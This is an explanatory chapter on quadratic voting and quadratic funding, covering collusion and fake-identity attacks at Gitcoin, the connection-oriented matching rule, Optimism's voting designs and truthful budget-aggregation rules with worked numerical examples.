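Under the bidding rules discussed so far, people offer less than a good is worth to them, some by more than others. Quadratic funding is meant to make people's payments reflect how much they care about a good. The idea comes from quadratic voting, in which people buy votes and pay the square of the number they buy.

### Paying the square for influence

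Suppose a town is deciding on a proposal that is worth $700 to Gus and $100 to Fay, and each extra vote has a one in 1,000 chance of deciding the result. A vote is then worth 70 cents to Gus and 10 cents to Fay. If votes cost 50 cents each, Fay buys none, and Gus keeps buying until his own votes noticeably change the odds. If *n* votes cost *n*² cents, one more vote costs about 2*n* cents, so Gus stops at 35 votes and Fay at 5, in proportion to what the proposal is worth to them. When everybody does this, the side with more at stake gets more votes.

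Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, point out that only a quadratic price has this property. If *n* votes cost *n*³ cents, Gus would buy only about 2.6 times as many as Fay. A longer paper with the same main title shows that the result approaches efficiency as the electorate grows, provided that people's values are independent. The efficiency loss generally shrinks in proportion to one over the number of voters.

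Goeree and Zhang (2016), in *One Man, One Bid*, derived the same price from the AGV rule, whose payments approach a multiple of the squared report in large groups. They tested it on 250 subjects in Zurich, in groups of three or eleven. Each subject was randomly assigned a preference for one of two options, with a stake of 70 points in a quarter of cases and 10 points in the rest. Subjects gained their stake if their preferred option won and lost it otherwise. They could buy up to ten votes, and each received the average of what the others had paid. After 20 rounds of both quadratic bidding and majority voting, each group chose one of these methods for another 20 rounds.

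| | Groups of three | Groups of eleven, cheaper votes | Groups of eleven, dearer votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups that chose bidding | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Share of the possible gain captured by bidding | 93.0% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| Share that error-free majority voting would have captured | 78.6% | 71.0% | 71.2% |

Bidding did better, even though subjects did not bid as the theory predicts. In groups of three, those with 70 points at stake should have bought five times as many votes as those with 10. They bought about 2.7 times as many, which is close to the square root of seven, the ratio that results if everyone spends the same fraction of their value on votes. Goeree and Zhang found that subjects did roughly that. Subjects with little at stake gained from bidding in every treatment because they collected rebates. Those with a lot at stake gained in groups of three but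 not in groups of eleven.

### The funding rule

Quadratic voting settles a question that somebody has already put to the vote. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, wanted a rule for cases where anyone can propose a project and nobody knows in advance who will benefit. Theirs works like this:

1. People give whatever they like to any project.
2. For each project, the organizer takes the square root of every contribution, adds up the roots and squares the total. The project receives that amount.
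3. A matching pool, usually from outside donors, pays the difference between that amount and the contributions.

For contributions *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives *F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)².

If four people give $1 each, the square roots of their gifts add up to 4, and the project receives the square of that sum, $16, of which $12 is subsidy. If one person gives $4, the root is 2 and the project receives $4, with no subsidy. The match comes from pairs of contributors, and each pair adds twice the square root of the product of their two gifts. Four people form six pairs, each adding $2. A lone contributor forms no pair, so the gift works like a private purchase. If the four people split evenly between two similar projects, each project would receive only $4.

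### Why the contributions lead to the efficient amount

Let *S* be the sum of the square roots of the contributions, so that *F* = *S*². If person *i* gives slightly more, the project receives *S*/√*c*ᵢ dollars for each extra dollar. In the group of four, *S* is 4, so an extra cent from one person raises the project's funding by 4 cents.

Let *V*ᵢ′ be what one more dollar of funding is worth to person *i*. A selfish person keeps giving until the extra funding is worth just what it costs them:

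*V*ᵢ′ × *S*/√*c*ᵢ = 1, or *V*ᵢ′ = √*c*ᵢ/*S*.

The right-hand side is the person's share of the sum of the roots. These shares add up to 1, so the *V*ᵢ′ do too, which means one more dollar of funding brings a total benefit of $1. With less funding, an extra dollar would bring more than $1 of benefit, and with more funding it would bring less, so this is the efficient amount.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carl are planting trees along their lane, and that planting worth *F* dollars has the values in the table.

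| | Value | Contribution without a match | Contribution with quadratic funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 12√*F* | $36 | $36 |
| Ben | 8√*F* | $0 | $16 |
| Carl | 4√*F* | $0 | $4 |
| Total spent on trees | | $36 | $144 |
| Total value minus spending | | $108 | $144 |

Ana, Ben and Carl contribute $36, $16 and $4 to planting. The square roots of their contributions are 6, 4 and 2, which sum to 12. The project receives the square of that sum, $144, and the pool pays $88 of it. A planner can infer how much each person values the next dollar of planting by dividing their root by 12, which gives 50 cents for Ana, 33 cents for Ben and 17 cents for Carl.

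*Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information* (Freitas and Maldonado, 2022) compares rules that raise each contribution to some power, add up the results and then undo the power. Among these rules, only the square root, a power of one-half, leads to the right amount of funding. Higher powers lead to too little funding and lower powers to too much.

Contributors must ignore what the subsidy costs whoever pays for it. If the three households paid the $88 themselves through equal taxes and considered those taxes when deciding what to give, Carl would give nothing, the others would give less, and the lane would spend about $56. Buterin and colleagues calculate that, in a large population, taxpayers who could also pay to reduce a project's funding would stop adding to it when another dollar of funding was worth about $2 to them together.

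Under quadratic funding, as under other voluntary rules, everyone giving nothing can be an equilibrium, because a project with only one contributor gets no match. Buterin and colleagues suggest letting people see the totals and add or withdraw contributions during a set period, and perhaps offering a bonus like Tabarrok's.

### A contribution is a best reply

Nobody reports a value under quadratic funding. People choose contributions, and the efficient result holds in equilibrium. The rule is not strategy-proof.

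Suppose Dora and Emil are funding a shared garden, and *F* dollars of funding is worth 8 ln *F* dollars to each of them. In equilibrium, each gives $4 and the garden receives the efficient $16. But if Dora convinces Emil that she will give only $1, his best contribution rises to $5.63. If she then gives $1, the garden receives $11.37, and Dora is 27 cents better off and Emil $4.36 worse off than in equilibrium.

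The tree planting is an exception, because Ana's best contribution is $36 whatever her neighbors give. Freitas and Maldonado show that this depends on how quickly extra funding loses its value. When funding rises by 1 percent, the value of the next dollar of planting falls by half a percent, and at exactly that rate a person's best contribution doesn't depend on anyone else's. If the value falls faster, as it does for the garden, people give less when others give more, and if it falls more slowly, they give more.

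### Contributors who have to guess

Buterin and colleagues assume that everyone knows everyone else's values. Suppose instead that the garden is worth either 4 ln *F* or 12 ln *F* to Dora, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The efficient amount is $12 in the first case and $20 in the second. If Emil knew which case held, he would give $5.33 in the first and $3.20 in the second. Since he doesn't, he gives $4.31, and the garden receives $10.83 in the first case and $21.66 in the second.

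These errors cost the pair about 6 cents on average. A planner who knew only the odds and always spent $16 would lose about 50 cents, so the contributions still carry useful information. But the result is no longer exactly efficient, and Freitas and Maldonado prove that such inefficiency is the normal case. If people's possible values include some that make the project worth funding and some that don't, quadratic funding can't be efficient for all of them. If the project is always worth funding, efficiency still requires special conditions. One is that everybody's values behave like those for the trees, because then people don't need to guess what others will give.

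Quadratic funding compares less favorably with a planner in large groups. Freitas and Maldonado simulated groups of up to 200 people, each equally likely to value a good at a certain level or at twice that level.

| Fall in the value of the next dollar when funding rises by 1% | Loss under quadratic funding, relative to a planner who knows only the odds |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25% | About a quarter |
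| 0.5% | None |
| 1% | Approaches the same loss |
| 1.5% | Nearly four times as large |

The planner does well here partly because it knows the exact odds in the simulation and because independent values average out in a crowd. A real planner would often have neither advantage. Still, quadratic voting becomes efficient as the electorate grows, and nothing in the table suggests that quadratic funding does too. Economists often assume the fastest rate in the table, 1.5 percent, for ordinary consumption.

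### A pool that runs out

The match grows roughly with the square of the number of contributors. If 100 people give $1 each, the match is $9,900, and if 1,000 people do, it is $999,000. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, concludes that any fixed pool will run short in most real uses. The usual solution, which the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin uses, is to divide every project's match by the same number *k*, chosen so that the matches add up to the pool. Each project keeps its direct contributions.

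With a smaller match, people have less reason to give. If *k* is 4, projects receive a quarter of the full match. In a group of four equal contributors, an extra dollar from one of them then brings the project $1.75 instead of $4. Each person stops giving when another dollar of funding is worth 57 cents to them, which is when it is worth $2.29 to the four together. The table shows the same calculation for other groups.

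| Number of equal contributors | Value of one more dollar to the group, full match | Quarter of the match | No match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| 4 | $1 | $2.29 | $4 |
| 100 | $1 | $3.88 | $100 |

Even a quarter of the match removes most of the underfunding in the group of 100. But the pool is no longer divided in the best way, since moving a dollar from the project with four backers to the one with 100 would gain $1.59. Buterin and colleagues argue that a shrunken match distorts all projects about equally, and the table supports this for large groups, where the value of one more dollar approaches *k*. Pasquini shows that the gaps between projects widen when the pool is smaller relative to the full match, and when some projects have many equal backers while others depend on a few large ones.

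In *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding*, Pasquini (2022) proposes dividing only the pool among the projects, in proportion to what the full rule would give them, and saving the contributions for a later round. He argues that this makes the last dollar equally valuable in every project. His equations imply only the weaker result that people give to a project only if its next dollar is worth more, by a certain margin, than the average across all projects. Not every project can beat the average, so the equations can't hold for all of them at once. The variant moves money toward underfunded projects, but he doesn't prove that the resulting division is optimal.

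### Contributors who care about one another

The match is sized for selfish donors, so it gives a project too much when donors care about each other. Suppose that Dora and Emil each value a dollar of the other's benefit from the garden at 50 cents. Each now gives as if the garden were worth 12 ln *F* instead of 8 ln *F*. The garden receives $24 instead of $16, and the total value minus the funding falls by about $1.50.

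Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, prove that quadratic funding gives a project too much money whenever at least one person cares about another's benefit. In equilibrium, the shares of the roots still add up to 1, but they now include sympathy. The next dollar's value to people for their own sake therefore adds up to less than $1, which means the project is overfunded. Weyl is partly correcting a rule he helped design. The result matters because people, like the Zurich students bidding for a textbook, are seldom entirely selfish.

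The proof measures the group's welfare by what people gain for themselves, so that a friend's pleasure doesn't count twice. Someone who thinks sympathy should count would consider some of the extra funding justified.

When the pool is fixed, the extra money comes from other projects. In an example from Miller and colleagues, two people benefit from one project and one person benefits equally from another, so the first project should receive more. But if the one person has many friends who donate out of sympathy, the second project's share grows with the number of friends until it takes almost the whole pool. Miller and colleagues designed a version of quadratic funding that discounts support from people who belong to the same groups.

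### One person with many names

All of these calculations assume that each contribution comes from a different person. If somebody divides *c* dollars among *k* identities, each identity gives *c*/*k*, and the project receives

(*k* × √(*c*/*k*))² = *kc*.

If a project's only donor gives $100 under one name, the project receives $100. If the donor splits the same $100 equally among four names, the project receives $400. With 100 names, it receives $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the matching pool. If the project is a front that passes its money to the donor, the donor keeps all of it.

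Shrinking the match makes the fraud less profitable but doesn't stop it. Buterin and colleagues consider a pool that pays a tenth of the full match and a person who gives $1 under each of 20 names. Under their formula, the project receives $58, including $18 for nine-tenths of the contributions. A second name is enough to make a profit. They leave out the $18, so they calculate that the project receives $40 and that the fraud is profitable only with more than ten names. That threshold does apply to Pasquini's variant, where the donor doesn't get the contributions back.

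Charging for each identity doesn't restore the rule either. If an identity costs $1, a person with $100 maximizes the project's funding by buying 50 identities and giving $1 under each, which brings the project $2,500. With $200, the same strategy brings in $10,000.

Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, prove a similar result for votes in organizations whose members hold digital tokens. If a wallet's votes equal the square root of its tokens, splitting the tokens evenly over *n* wallets multiplies the votes by √*n*. Once each wallet carries a fee, the best attack yields votes in proportion to the money spent, which the square root was supposed to prevent. The researchers applied this to past decisions at the crypto exchange Uniswap. If Uniswap had used the square-root rule, an attacker could have won a $300 million vote with about $75,000. The same money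 in one wallet would have bought less than half a percent of the votes needed. The proof covers every voting rule based only on wallet balances, so an organizer has to find out who owns the wallets to prevent such attacks.

Checking identities doesn't stop real people from colluding. If 100 people each give $1,000 to a project they secretly own, and the pool pays a tenth of the full match, the project receives $1.09 million, or $10,900 per person. Buterin and colleagues expect such groups to fall apart because each member gains by cheating the rest. Someone who keeps the $1,000 and still takes an equal share loses only about $200 of the payout. Members no longer gain by cheating if they can see who has paid and exclude anyone who hasn't.

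## What have strategic contributors done to quadratic funding in practice?

Gitcoin has used quadratic funding since 2019 to divide matching money among open-source software projects. Colluding groups can hold together there because donations are public and the same projects return every few months. Gitcoin's rounds are the main source of evidence on how real contributors behave under quadratic funding. It is much easier to tell from them what donors did than why they did it, so a suspicious pattern is not necessarily manipulation.

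### Founders who back each other

Suppose two founders each have $100 to raise money for their own projects. If both put everything into their own project, each project receives $100 and no match. If each gives $50 to both projects, the full match brings each project to $200. Pasquini points out that each founder still has a reason to cheat, because one who accepts the other's $50 but puts the whole $100 into their own project raises $291 for it, while the other project gets $50. The deal should therefore fail in a single round, but founders who expect to meet again can punish a cheat by giving nothing next time.

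A small match makes these deals less profitable but doesn't eliminate the profit. If 25 founders each give $4 to all 25 of their projects, and the pool pays a twentieth of the full match, each project receives $220 in donations and matching funds for the $100 its founder spent. A founder still breaks even when about 60 percent of the promised donations arrive.

Pasquini looked for reciprocal donations in Gitcoin's rounds 7 and 8, held between September and December 2020. He used the platform's list of each project's team members, and counted a donation as reciprocal if the team that received it also gave to the donor's project. About two in ten donations by team members were reciprocal. He considers this a lower bound, since the list may leave out some members.

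Collusion is only one possible explanation for the measured reciprocity. People who write related software know one another's work and might support it without any deal. Pasquini's best test relies on each category of projects having its own matching pool. Founders in different categories didn't compete for the same money, so they had more to gain from trading donations. The reciprocity rate was slightly higher between categories, at 23 percent. But once he adjusted for the number of projects in each category, only one of the three main categories showed the expected pattern, and teams in another favored projects in their own category. He concludes that the incentive to trade has a small effect.

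Donors also spread small sums across many projects. In round 7, half of all donations were under $5, and the average donor made about seven. A founder trading donations would do this, but so would an enthusiast who had learned that a few dollars can attract a large match. Either way, it uses up the matching pool. In the main categories, the full match exceeded the pool within four days. By the end of round 7 it was 12 to 20 times the pool, and in one category of round 8 it was about 120 times. Donors gave somewhat less as the match shrank, as the theory predicts.

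### Campaigning for donors

Because the match grows with the number of donors, a founder can gain without a secret deal by finding many people who will each give a dollar. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds on the platform, and six said that quadratic funding gave too much to the most popular projects. One said that donors have no time to read all the descriptions, so they pick names they remember. The same manager thought the problem partly corrects itself, because projects that promote themselves heavily but deliver nothing lose their supporters after a round or two.

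Some projects went beyond advertising and offered or hinted at rewards for donors. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief*, which the platform's antifraud team wrote after round 14 in 2022, mentions payments to influencers who announced that a project would probably reward its donors with free tokens. One project handed out digital badges during the round, and another offered donors a special role in its chat group. Users reported that the badges noticeably increased donations, but the team had not yet checked this. The team also had no clear definition of an improper reward and had allowed some similar gifts in the past.

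A cap on each project's match limits how much a campaign can win. According to *Gitcoin Grants Rounds*, a timeline that an AI model compiled from forum posts, users complained that one project had taken about 65 percent of a category's money in round 11. In round 12, Gitcoin capped every project's match at 2.5 percent.

### Screening for fake donors

At Gitcoin, people donated from multiple accounts, and the antifraud team tried to count them. Bennett and colleagues only calculated what fake identities could do to votes at Uniswap and four other organizations.

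In round 14, Gitcoin had two defenses against fake accounts. Donors could raise the weight of their donations in the matching formula from 50 percent to as much as 150 percent by linking accounts such as GitHub or Google. The antifraud team then searched for fake accounts among those that had donated. Human reviewers judged random samples, and a machine-learning model used their judgments, along with some fixed rules, to flag other accounts. Flagged accounts no longer affected the match.

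| Round | Estimated share of accounts that were fake | Share of accounts flagged | Flags for every 100 estimated fakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 6.4% | 5.3% | 83 |
| 12 | 16.4% | 27.9% | 170 |
| 13 | 14.1% | 11.9% | 84 |
| 14 | 22.1% | 35.8% | 162 |

In round 14, the team flagged 16,073 of 44,886 accounts but estimated that only about 9,900 were fake. It therefore probably flagged at least 6,000 genuine donors, more than one in six of all genuine donors. The team partly blames a cut in human reviews from 12,000 to 3,000, which saved $10,000 to $15,000. In rounds 11 and 13, it flagged fewer accounts than it thought were fake, so some fake accounts must have kept their influence.

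The brief also reports that screening in round 14 prevented $879,000 of fraud, or 25.4 percent. This figure is probably too high because it covers all flagged accounts, including genuine ones. The estimates of fake accounts are sounder, but they rest on reviewers' judgments, and nobody could confirm who was behind each account.

The motive is even harder to establish. The team thought a large share of the fake accounts belonged to "airdrop farmers", people who donate in the hope that a project will later give free tokens to all its supporters. Someone who does this from 20 accounts distorts the match as much as a thief would, even if they have no interest in the matching pool. The team said it couldn't infer why a new user was donating, and that organized groups may mix both aims to avoid detection. The 22 percent is therefore an estimate of fake accounts, and the share of them used to try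 to steal from the pool is unknown.

*Rethinking FDD*, a later post on Gitcoin's forum, questions the antifraud team's assumption that a round without fake accounts is a good one. It points out that founders and real donors can still exchange bribes and favors.

### Paying for agreement between groups

Gitcoin's next defense changed the matching formula. Because quadratic funding overpays projects whose donors care about one another, Miller and colleagues designed a version that pays only when different groups support the same project. They call it connection-oriented quadratic funding, or CO-QF. Gitcoin's users mostly know it as cluster matching or COCM. It works like this:

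1. The organizer sorts donors into groups. A donor can belong to several, with weights that add up to 1.
2. For each project, the organizer compares two groups at a time and leaves out anyone who belongs to both.
3. The organizer adds up what the remaining members of each group gave to the project, after multiplying each donation by the donor's weight in that group.
4. The organizer multiplies the two sums, takes the square root and doubles it. The result is zero if only one of the groups supports the project.
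5. The organizer adds up the results for all pairs of groups, then scales every project's total to fit the pool.

If every donor is a group of one, this is ordinary quadratic funding.

The hard part is choosing the groups. Gitcoin first looked at public records of which events people had attended and which organizations they had joined, but only about 20 percent of its donors appeared in them. It settled on grouping donors by the projects they gave to. Each donor belongs to the group of every project they funded, with a weight equal to the share of their total giving that went to that project.

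The effect is large for some donors. If four people each give $1 to the same project, it earns a $12 match under ordinary quadratic funding. The table shows the match before scaling.

| What else the four donors support | Ordinary quadratic funding | CO-QF with projects as groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $12 | $0 |
| Each gives $1 to the same second project | $12 | $0 |
| Two give $1 to a second project, two give $1 to a third | $12 | $2 |
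| Each gives $1 to a different project | $12 | $6 |

All of a project's donors belong to its own group, so no other group can supply outside supporters. The match depends on the other projects these donors support. A donor who gives to only one project therefore adds nothing to its match, whether the donor is the simplest kind of fake account or a friend of the founder.

The second row of the table shows the rule's main weakness. If four strangers study the list and independently choose the same two projects, the projects earn nothing from their agreement. One round manager told Miller and colleagues that this had happened to people who had followed projects over several rounds and reached the same conclusion about them.

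The designers had already abandoned two other versions. The first guaranteed that when members of a group gave more, the match would grow only with the square root of the increase. It took an extra square root of a donation whenever the donor had any connection to the other group in the pair. At Gitcoin nearly everybody had such a connection, so the money was divided almost evenly, and people worried that good projects weren't getting more than bad ones. The second grouped donors by the exact list of projects they supported. Colluding donors could get around it by each giving a little to a different set of extra projects, which put each of them in a separate group.

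The version that Gitcoin adopted makes that trick more expensive because small donations carry small weights. Suppose someone controls 100 accounts, and each gives $1 to a front project they own and 10 cents to a different real project. Ordinary quadratic funding would assign the front project a match of $9,900 before scaling, while the new formula assigns it $900. If the pool pays a tenth of that, the fraudster still receives $90 in matching funds for the $10 given away. This requires 100 other projects in the round, and the match would be smaller with fewer.

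### The evidence for CO-QF

Since late 2023, Gitcoin has let round managers choose between the old rule, the new one and a blend of the two. Miller and colleagues count 38 rounds that gave out about $4.5 million. In 32 of them, worth about $4 million, managers chose the new rule or a blend. The paper reports an adoption rate of 89 percent, which fits the share of the money. The share of rounds is 84 percent.

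All eight interviewees thought that CO-QF divided the money better than ordinary quadratic funding. One said that managers now warned projects not to game the system. Half worried that CO-QF would discourage people from taking part, since a donation no longer always raises the match and advertising pays less. The interviewees knew the system well, but there were only a few of them, and they are also the people who choose the rule.

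The paper also simulates 25 donors, in five groups of five, who care about one another to varying degrees and decide how much to give to one project with an unlimited matching pool. CO-QF came closer to the best possible total than either ordinary quadratic funding or plain donations across the levels of sympathy tested, even when group membership poorly predicted who cared about whom. But the simulated donors couldn't change groups, whereas at Gitcoin a donor can join a new group with a small gift.

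Miller and colleagues designed the rule they evaluated, CO-QF, and one of them worked part-time for Gitcoin while designing the final version. They disclose this, and they interviewed only people they hadn't spoken with before. They don't prove that honest giving is anyone's best choice under CO-QF, and they leave open how to make people report their groups truthfully. They report no counts of fake accounts or traded donations before and after the change, so the claim that the new rule reduces manipulation depends on the formula and the managers' impressions.

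### The round of October 2025

Gitcoin's 24th round (GG24) used all of these defenses together. The donation platform Giveth ran GG24's two quadratic funding rounds from October 14 to 28, 2025. Donors needed a minimum score from Passport, an identity service. The match ignored donations of $1 or less, and each project's match was capped. Giveth then calculated the results with CO-QF (Giveth 2025).

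| | Developer tools | Interoperability and analytics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projects | 55 | 23 |
| Donors | 1,028 | 328 |
| Donations | $29,739 | $6,918 |
| Matching pool | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Cap on one project's match | $10,000 | $15,000 |

Giveth also searched the data by hand for fake donors who had passed the identity checks. Removing the ones it found would have made no practical difference to the match, so it published the results without removing anyone. This is the most direct evidence that the combined defenses worked against the fakes that Giveth could recognize. It does not cover traded donations or bribes between real people.

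Across both rounds, the pool added about $8 for every dollar donated, so a few donors could direct a lot of matching money. Ten projects in the developer round reached the $10,000 cap and took half the pool. Human Passport reached it with 604 donors and DeVouch with 29. Giveth reads a high match per donor as a sign of diverse support, but the figure also depends on the cap, which kept Human Passport's low.

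These defenses also reduced matching money for a project that nobody had accused of wrongdoing. In the discussion under Giveth's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), a founder of the software project Recon asked why it had ranked fifth in money raised and thirteenth in number of donors but only 28th in matching money. Giveth replied that only nine of Recon's donations, worth about $150, had qualified for a match. Four of those came from people who had given to no other project, so CO-QF reduced their effect.

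Well-known projects still did best under the new formula. *Mapping Problems to Capital*, an analysis of GG24 on Gitcoin's forum, found that donors favored visible tools such as wallets over the basic software those tools depend on. Three projects that developers use daily each received less than 30 percent of the maximum match. The analysis raises the question of whether such projects should have to market themselves, or whether this "selects for the wrong behaviours". Donors can produce this result honestly, by supporting what they know.

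### Secret ballots and a mixture of rules

Quadratic funding now handles only part of Gitcoin's money. In April 2025, Gitcoin ran it alongside retroactive funding, which pays projects for what they have already achieved (Gitcoin, 2026). A later round, GG24, divided about $1.8 million among six areas, and only $300,000 of that went through quadratic funding. Separate teams ran the other areas with methods such as direct grants, retroactive funding and conviction voting, in which support for a proposal counts for more the longer people maintain it. Gitcoin reasoned that no single method suits every kind of public good.

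The privacy area used a secret ballot called MACI. Voters encrypt their votes and get no receipt, so they can't prove to anyone how they voted. A founder who buys votes therefore can't tell whether the sellers voted as promised, and members of a colluding group can't tell who broke the agreement.

Gitcoin says that MACI prevented vote buying and bribery in GG24, but gives no measurement. One would be hard to produce, because MACI hides the votes an investigator would need to see. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by the forum users dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, describes MACI's resistance to collusion as theoretical and says that MACI is still too awkward to use for very large votes.

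Gitcoin closed the business unit that built its grants software in mid-2025, and a small team has run the grants program since then. One part of GG24 continued until March 2026, according to *GG24 Public Goods Tooling Development Round*. Gitcoin scheduled the next round, GG25, for the second quarter in its 2026 budget. Gitcoin's founder wanted to use that round to try investing in promising projects instead of only giving them money.

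### Trading votes at Optimism

Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, also pays projects for past results. It chooses the voters who divide the money, so nobody can vote under several names, but voters can still collude. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies the three voting methods that Optimism used in its first four rounds.

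The first round used quadratic voting, where each voter's support for a project is the square root of the votes they put on it. Suppose two voters have 100 votes each and favor different projects. If each votes only for their favorite, each project gets a support of 10. If they agree to split their votes evenly between the two projects, each project gets 2√50, or about 14.1, which is √2 times as much. The gain is larger in a bigger group, and ten voters with ten different favorites could each gain a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

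Two founders can make the same trade under quadratic funding, and in both cases one side can break the deal. If a voter accepts the other's 50 votes but puts all 100 of their own on their favorite, that favorite gets 17.1 and the other voter's favorite gets 7.1. Yu and colleagues expect such deals to last only if the same people vote together round after round, so they suggest replacing the voters regularly.

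The second round divided the money according to each project's average vote, and the third and fourth used versions of the median. If the count leaves out people who didn't vote on a project, its opponents can hurt it by voting near zero. If ten voters give a project 90 on average and five opponents give it close to zero, its average falls to 60. The median can drop much further. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a project has four votes of 0 and four of 100, so its average and median are both 50. One more vote of 0 lowers the average to 44 and the median to 0.

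Counting everyone who didn't vote as a zero solves this for the average. With the median, it would leave most projects with nothing, because few voters look at more than a small part of the list. Optimism added minimum vote counts and limits on votes, though Yu and colleagues think attacks are still plausible. dwddao and colleagues point out that the median resists voters with a conflict of interest but also narrows the differences between projects. The top 1 percent received only six times as much as the median project.

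Yu and colleagues also simulated attacks on all three methods 10,000 times, with 133 voters and 374 projects. They tentatively recommend quadratic voting, which was by far the hardest to distort when projects organized their supporters. But much of its advantage may come from the way they modeled the attacks. In their formulas, the attack on quadratic voting leaves other voters' ballots unchanged, while the attacks on the average and the median reduce every vote outside the colluding group to almost nothing. The simulation also used randomly generated preferences, so it can't show whether any of Optimism's voters ever made such a deal.

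## Can a fixed budget be divided truthfully without charging anyone?

Like Optimism's voters, residents who help spend a city's budget divide money without paying for their votes. This practice, called participatory budgeting, began in Brazil and has spread to more than 3,000 cities, according to *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019). Usually each resident picks a few projects from a list, and the city funds the most popular ones. Because the city has already raised the money, free riding on the bill is no longer a problem. But the organizer also gives up the payments that made the pivotal mechanism truthful.

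### Why honesty is harder without payments

Without payments, lying hurts a voter only if it makes the result worse for them. Suppose 101 residents choose between a park, a library and a pool, and the option with the most votes wins. Fifty vote for the park, 50 for the library and one for the pool, and ties go to the park. If the pool's only supporter prefers the library to the park, they do better by voting for the library.

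Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) proved that when there are at least three options, any of them can win, and people may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof voting rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets their favorite. The theorem doesn't cover lotteries. A town could draw one ballot at random and adopt its top choice, and nobody would have a reason to lie. But *Truthful compromise and insurance on a sphere* (Chen and Wang, 2026) cites Gibbard's later result that all truthful lotteries work this way if they never pick a plainly inferior option.

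The theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order, which is implausible for some decisions. Suppose three residents want the library to open for 20, 40 and 60 hours a week, and each is less happy the further the hours are from their ideal. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If the town takes the median, 40 hours, the third resident gains nothing by asking for 100, which leaves the median at 40, or for fewer than 40, which lowers it. If the town took the average, also 40, asking for 100 would raise it to about 53, closer to the 60 that resident wants.

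### Three neighbors and $600

Dividing a budget is similar, except that there are several numbers to choose and they have to add up to the total. In the model that Freeman and colleagues use, each voter submits an ideal split and prefers results closer to it, with distance measured as the sum of the gaps on all the items. Equivalently, each voter wants as much of the budget as possible spent the way they would have spent it.

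Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl have $600 to divide between gravel and trees. Ana and Ben want to spend it all on gravel, (1, 0), and Carl wants an even split, (0.5, 0.5). The average of the three is (5/6, 1/6), or $500 for gravel and $100 for trees. If Carl claims to want only trees, (0, 1), the average moves to (2/3, 1/3).

| | Gravel | Trees | Distance from Carl's ideal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average, Carl honest | $500 | $100 | $400 |
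| Average, Carl claims to want only trees | $400 | $200 | $200 |
| Independent markets, Carl honest | $400 | $200 | $200 |
| Independent markets, Carl claims to want only trees | $400 | $200 | $200 |

The last two rows show a rule from Freeman and colleagues that gives Carl nothing to gain from the lie. It belongs to a family they call moving-phantom mechanisms, which add computed votes, or phantoms, to the real ones:

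1. Each voter submits an ideal split.
2. For each item, the organizer adds a set of phantom votes. There is one more phantom than there are voters, and every item gets the same set.
3. The phantoms start at zero and rise along paths that the organizer fixed beforehand. At every moment, each item's provisional share is the median of its real and phantom votes.
4. The phantoms stop when the medians add up to the budget.

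Under the independent-markets rule, the phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise. For the three neighbors, they stop at $0, $200, $400 and $600. Including the phantoms, the votes on gravel are 0, 200, 300, 400, 600, 600 and 600, so the median is $400. The votes on trees are 0, 0, 0, 200, 300, 400 and 600, so the median is $200. If Carl moves his gravel vote from 300 to 0 and his trees vote from 300 to 600, neither vote crosses the median, so the split doesn't change. If he claims to want $500 for gravel and $100 for trees, the budget is split that way, which is further from his ideal.

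Carl gets the same result that his best lie would have got him under the averaging rule, which is an example of the revelation principle. Freeman and colleagues prove that the independent-markets rule always gives the equilibrium result of a game in which each voter has one credit per item and spends as much of each credit as they like, and the budget is divided in proportion to the credits spent on each item.

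### Why the moving phantoms don't reward lies

With two items, the phantoms under this rule always stop in the same place, but with three or more, their final position depends on the votes, so it might seem open to manipulation. Suppose Fay, Gus and Hugo are dividing $1,000.

| | Roads | Parks | Library | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fay's ideal | $0 | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Gus's ideal | $500 | $500 | $0 | $1,000 |
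| Hugo's ideal | $900 | $0 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Medians with phantoms at 0, 333, 667 and 1,000 | $500 | $500 | $333 | $1,333 |
| Medians with phantoms at 0, 200, 400 and 600 | $400 | $400 | $200 | $1,000 |

The phantoms stop at the positions in the last row, and the result is $800 from Fay's ideal. Suppose she claims to want everything spent on the library. If the phantoms stayed where they were, parks would fall to $200 and the other two medians wouldn't move, so she would be $200 worse off. To assign the $200 taken from parks, the phantoms have to rise to 0, 250, 500 and 750, which makes the final split $500, $250 and $250. Half of the $200 goes to roads, which she doesn't want at all, and the result is now $1,000 from her ideal.

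The general proof has the same two steps. If the phantoms stay fixed, a lie can move each median only away from the liar's ideal. The phantoms then shift the total just enough to balance the budget, and this adjustment is never larger than the harm already done. Even if the whole adjustment favored the liar, they would do no better than by telling the truth.

Rules similar to independent markets can fail to be truthful. Independent markets gets its name because it can be interpreted as giving each voter $1 to spend in a separate market for each item, with the prices becoming the budget shares. An older rule gives each voter a single dollar for all the markets together. Freeman and colleagues show that a voter can gain under that rule by claiming to care about only one item. If two voters had the ideals of Fay and Gus, each item would get a third of the budget. The voter with Fay's ideal could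 change this to half for the library and a quarter for each of the other items by naming only the library.

With two items, Hervé Moulin's work on medians implies that phantom rules are the only truthful rules that treat all voters alike, treat all items alike, and change the division only slightly when a vote changes slightly. With three or more items, de Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, found other such rules, but proved that these are subject to the same limits on fairness as phantom rules.

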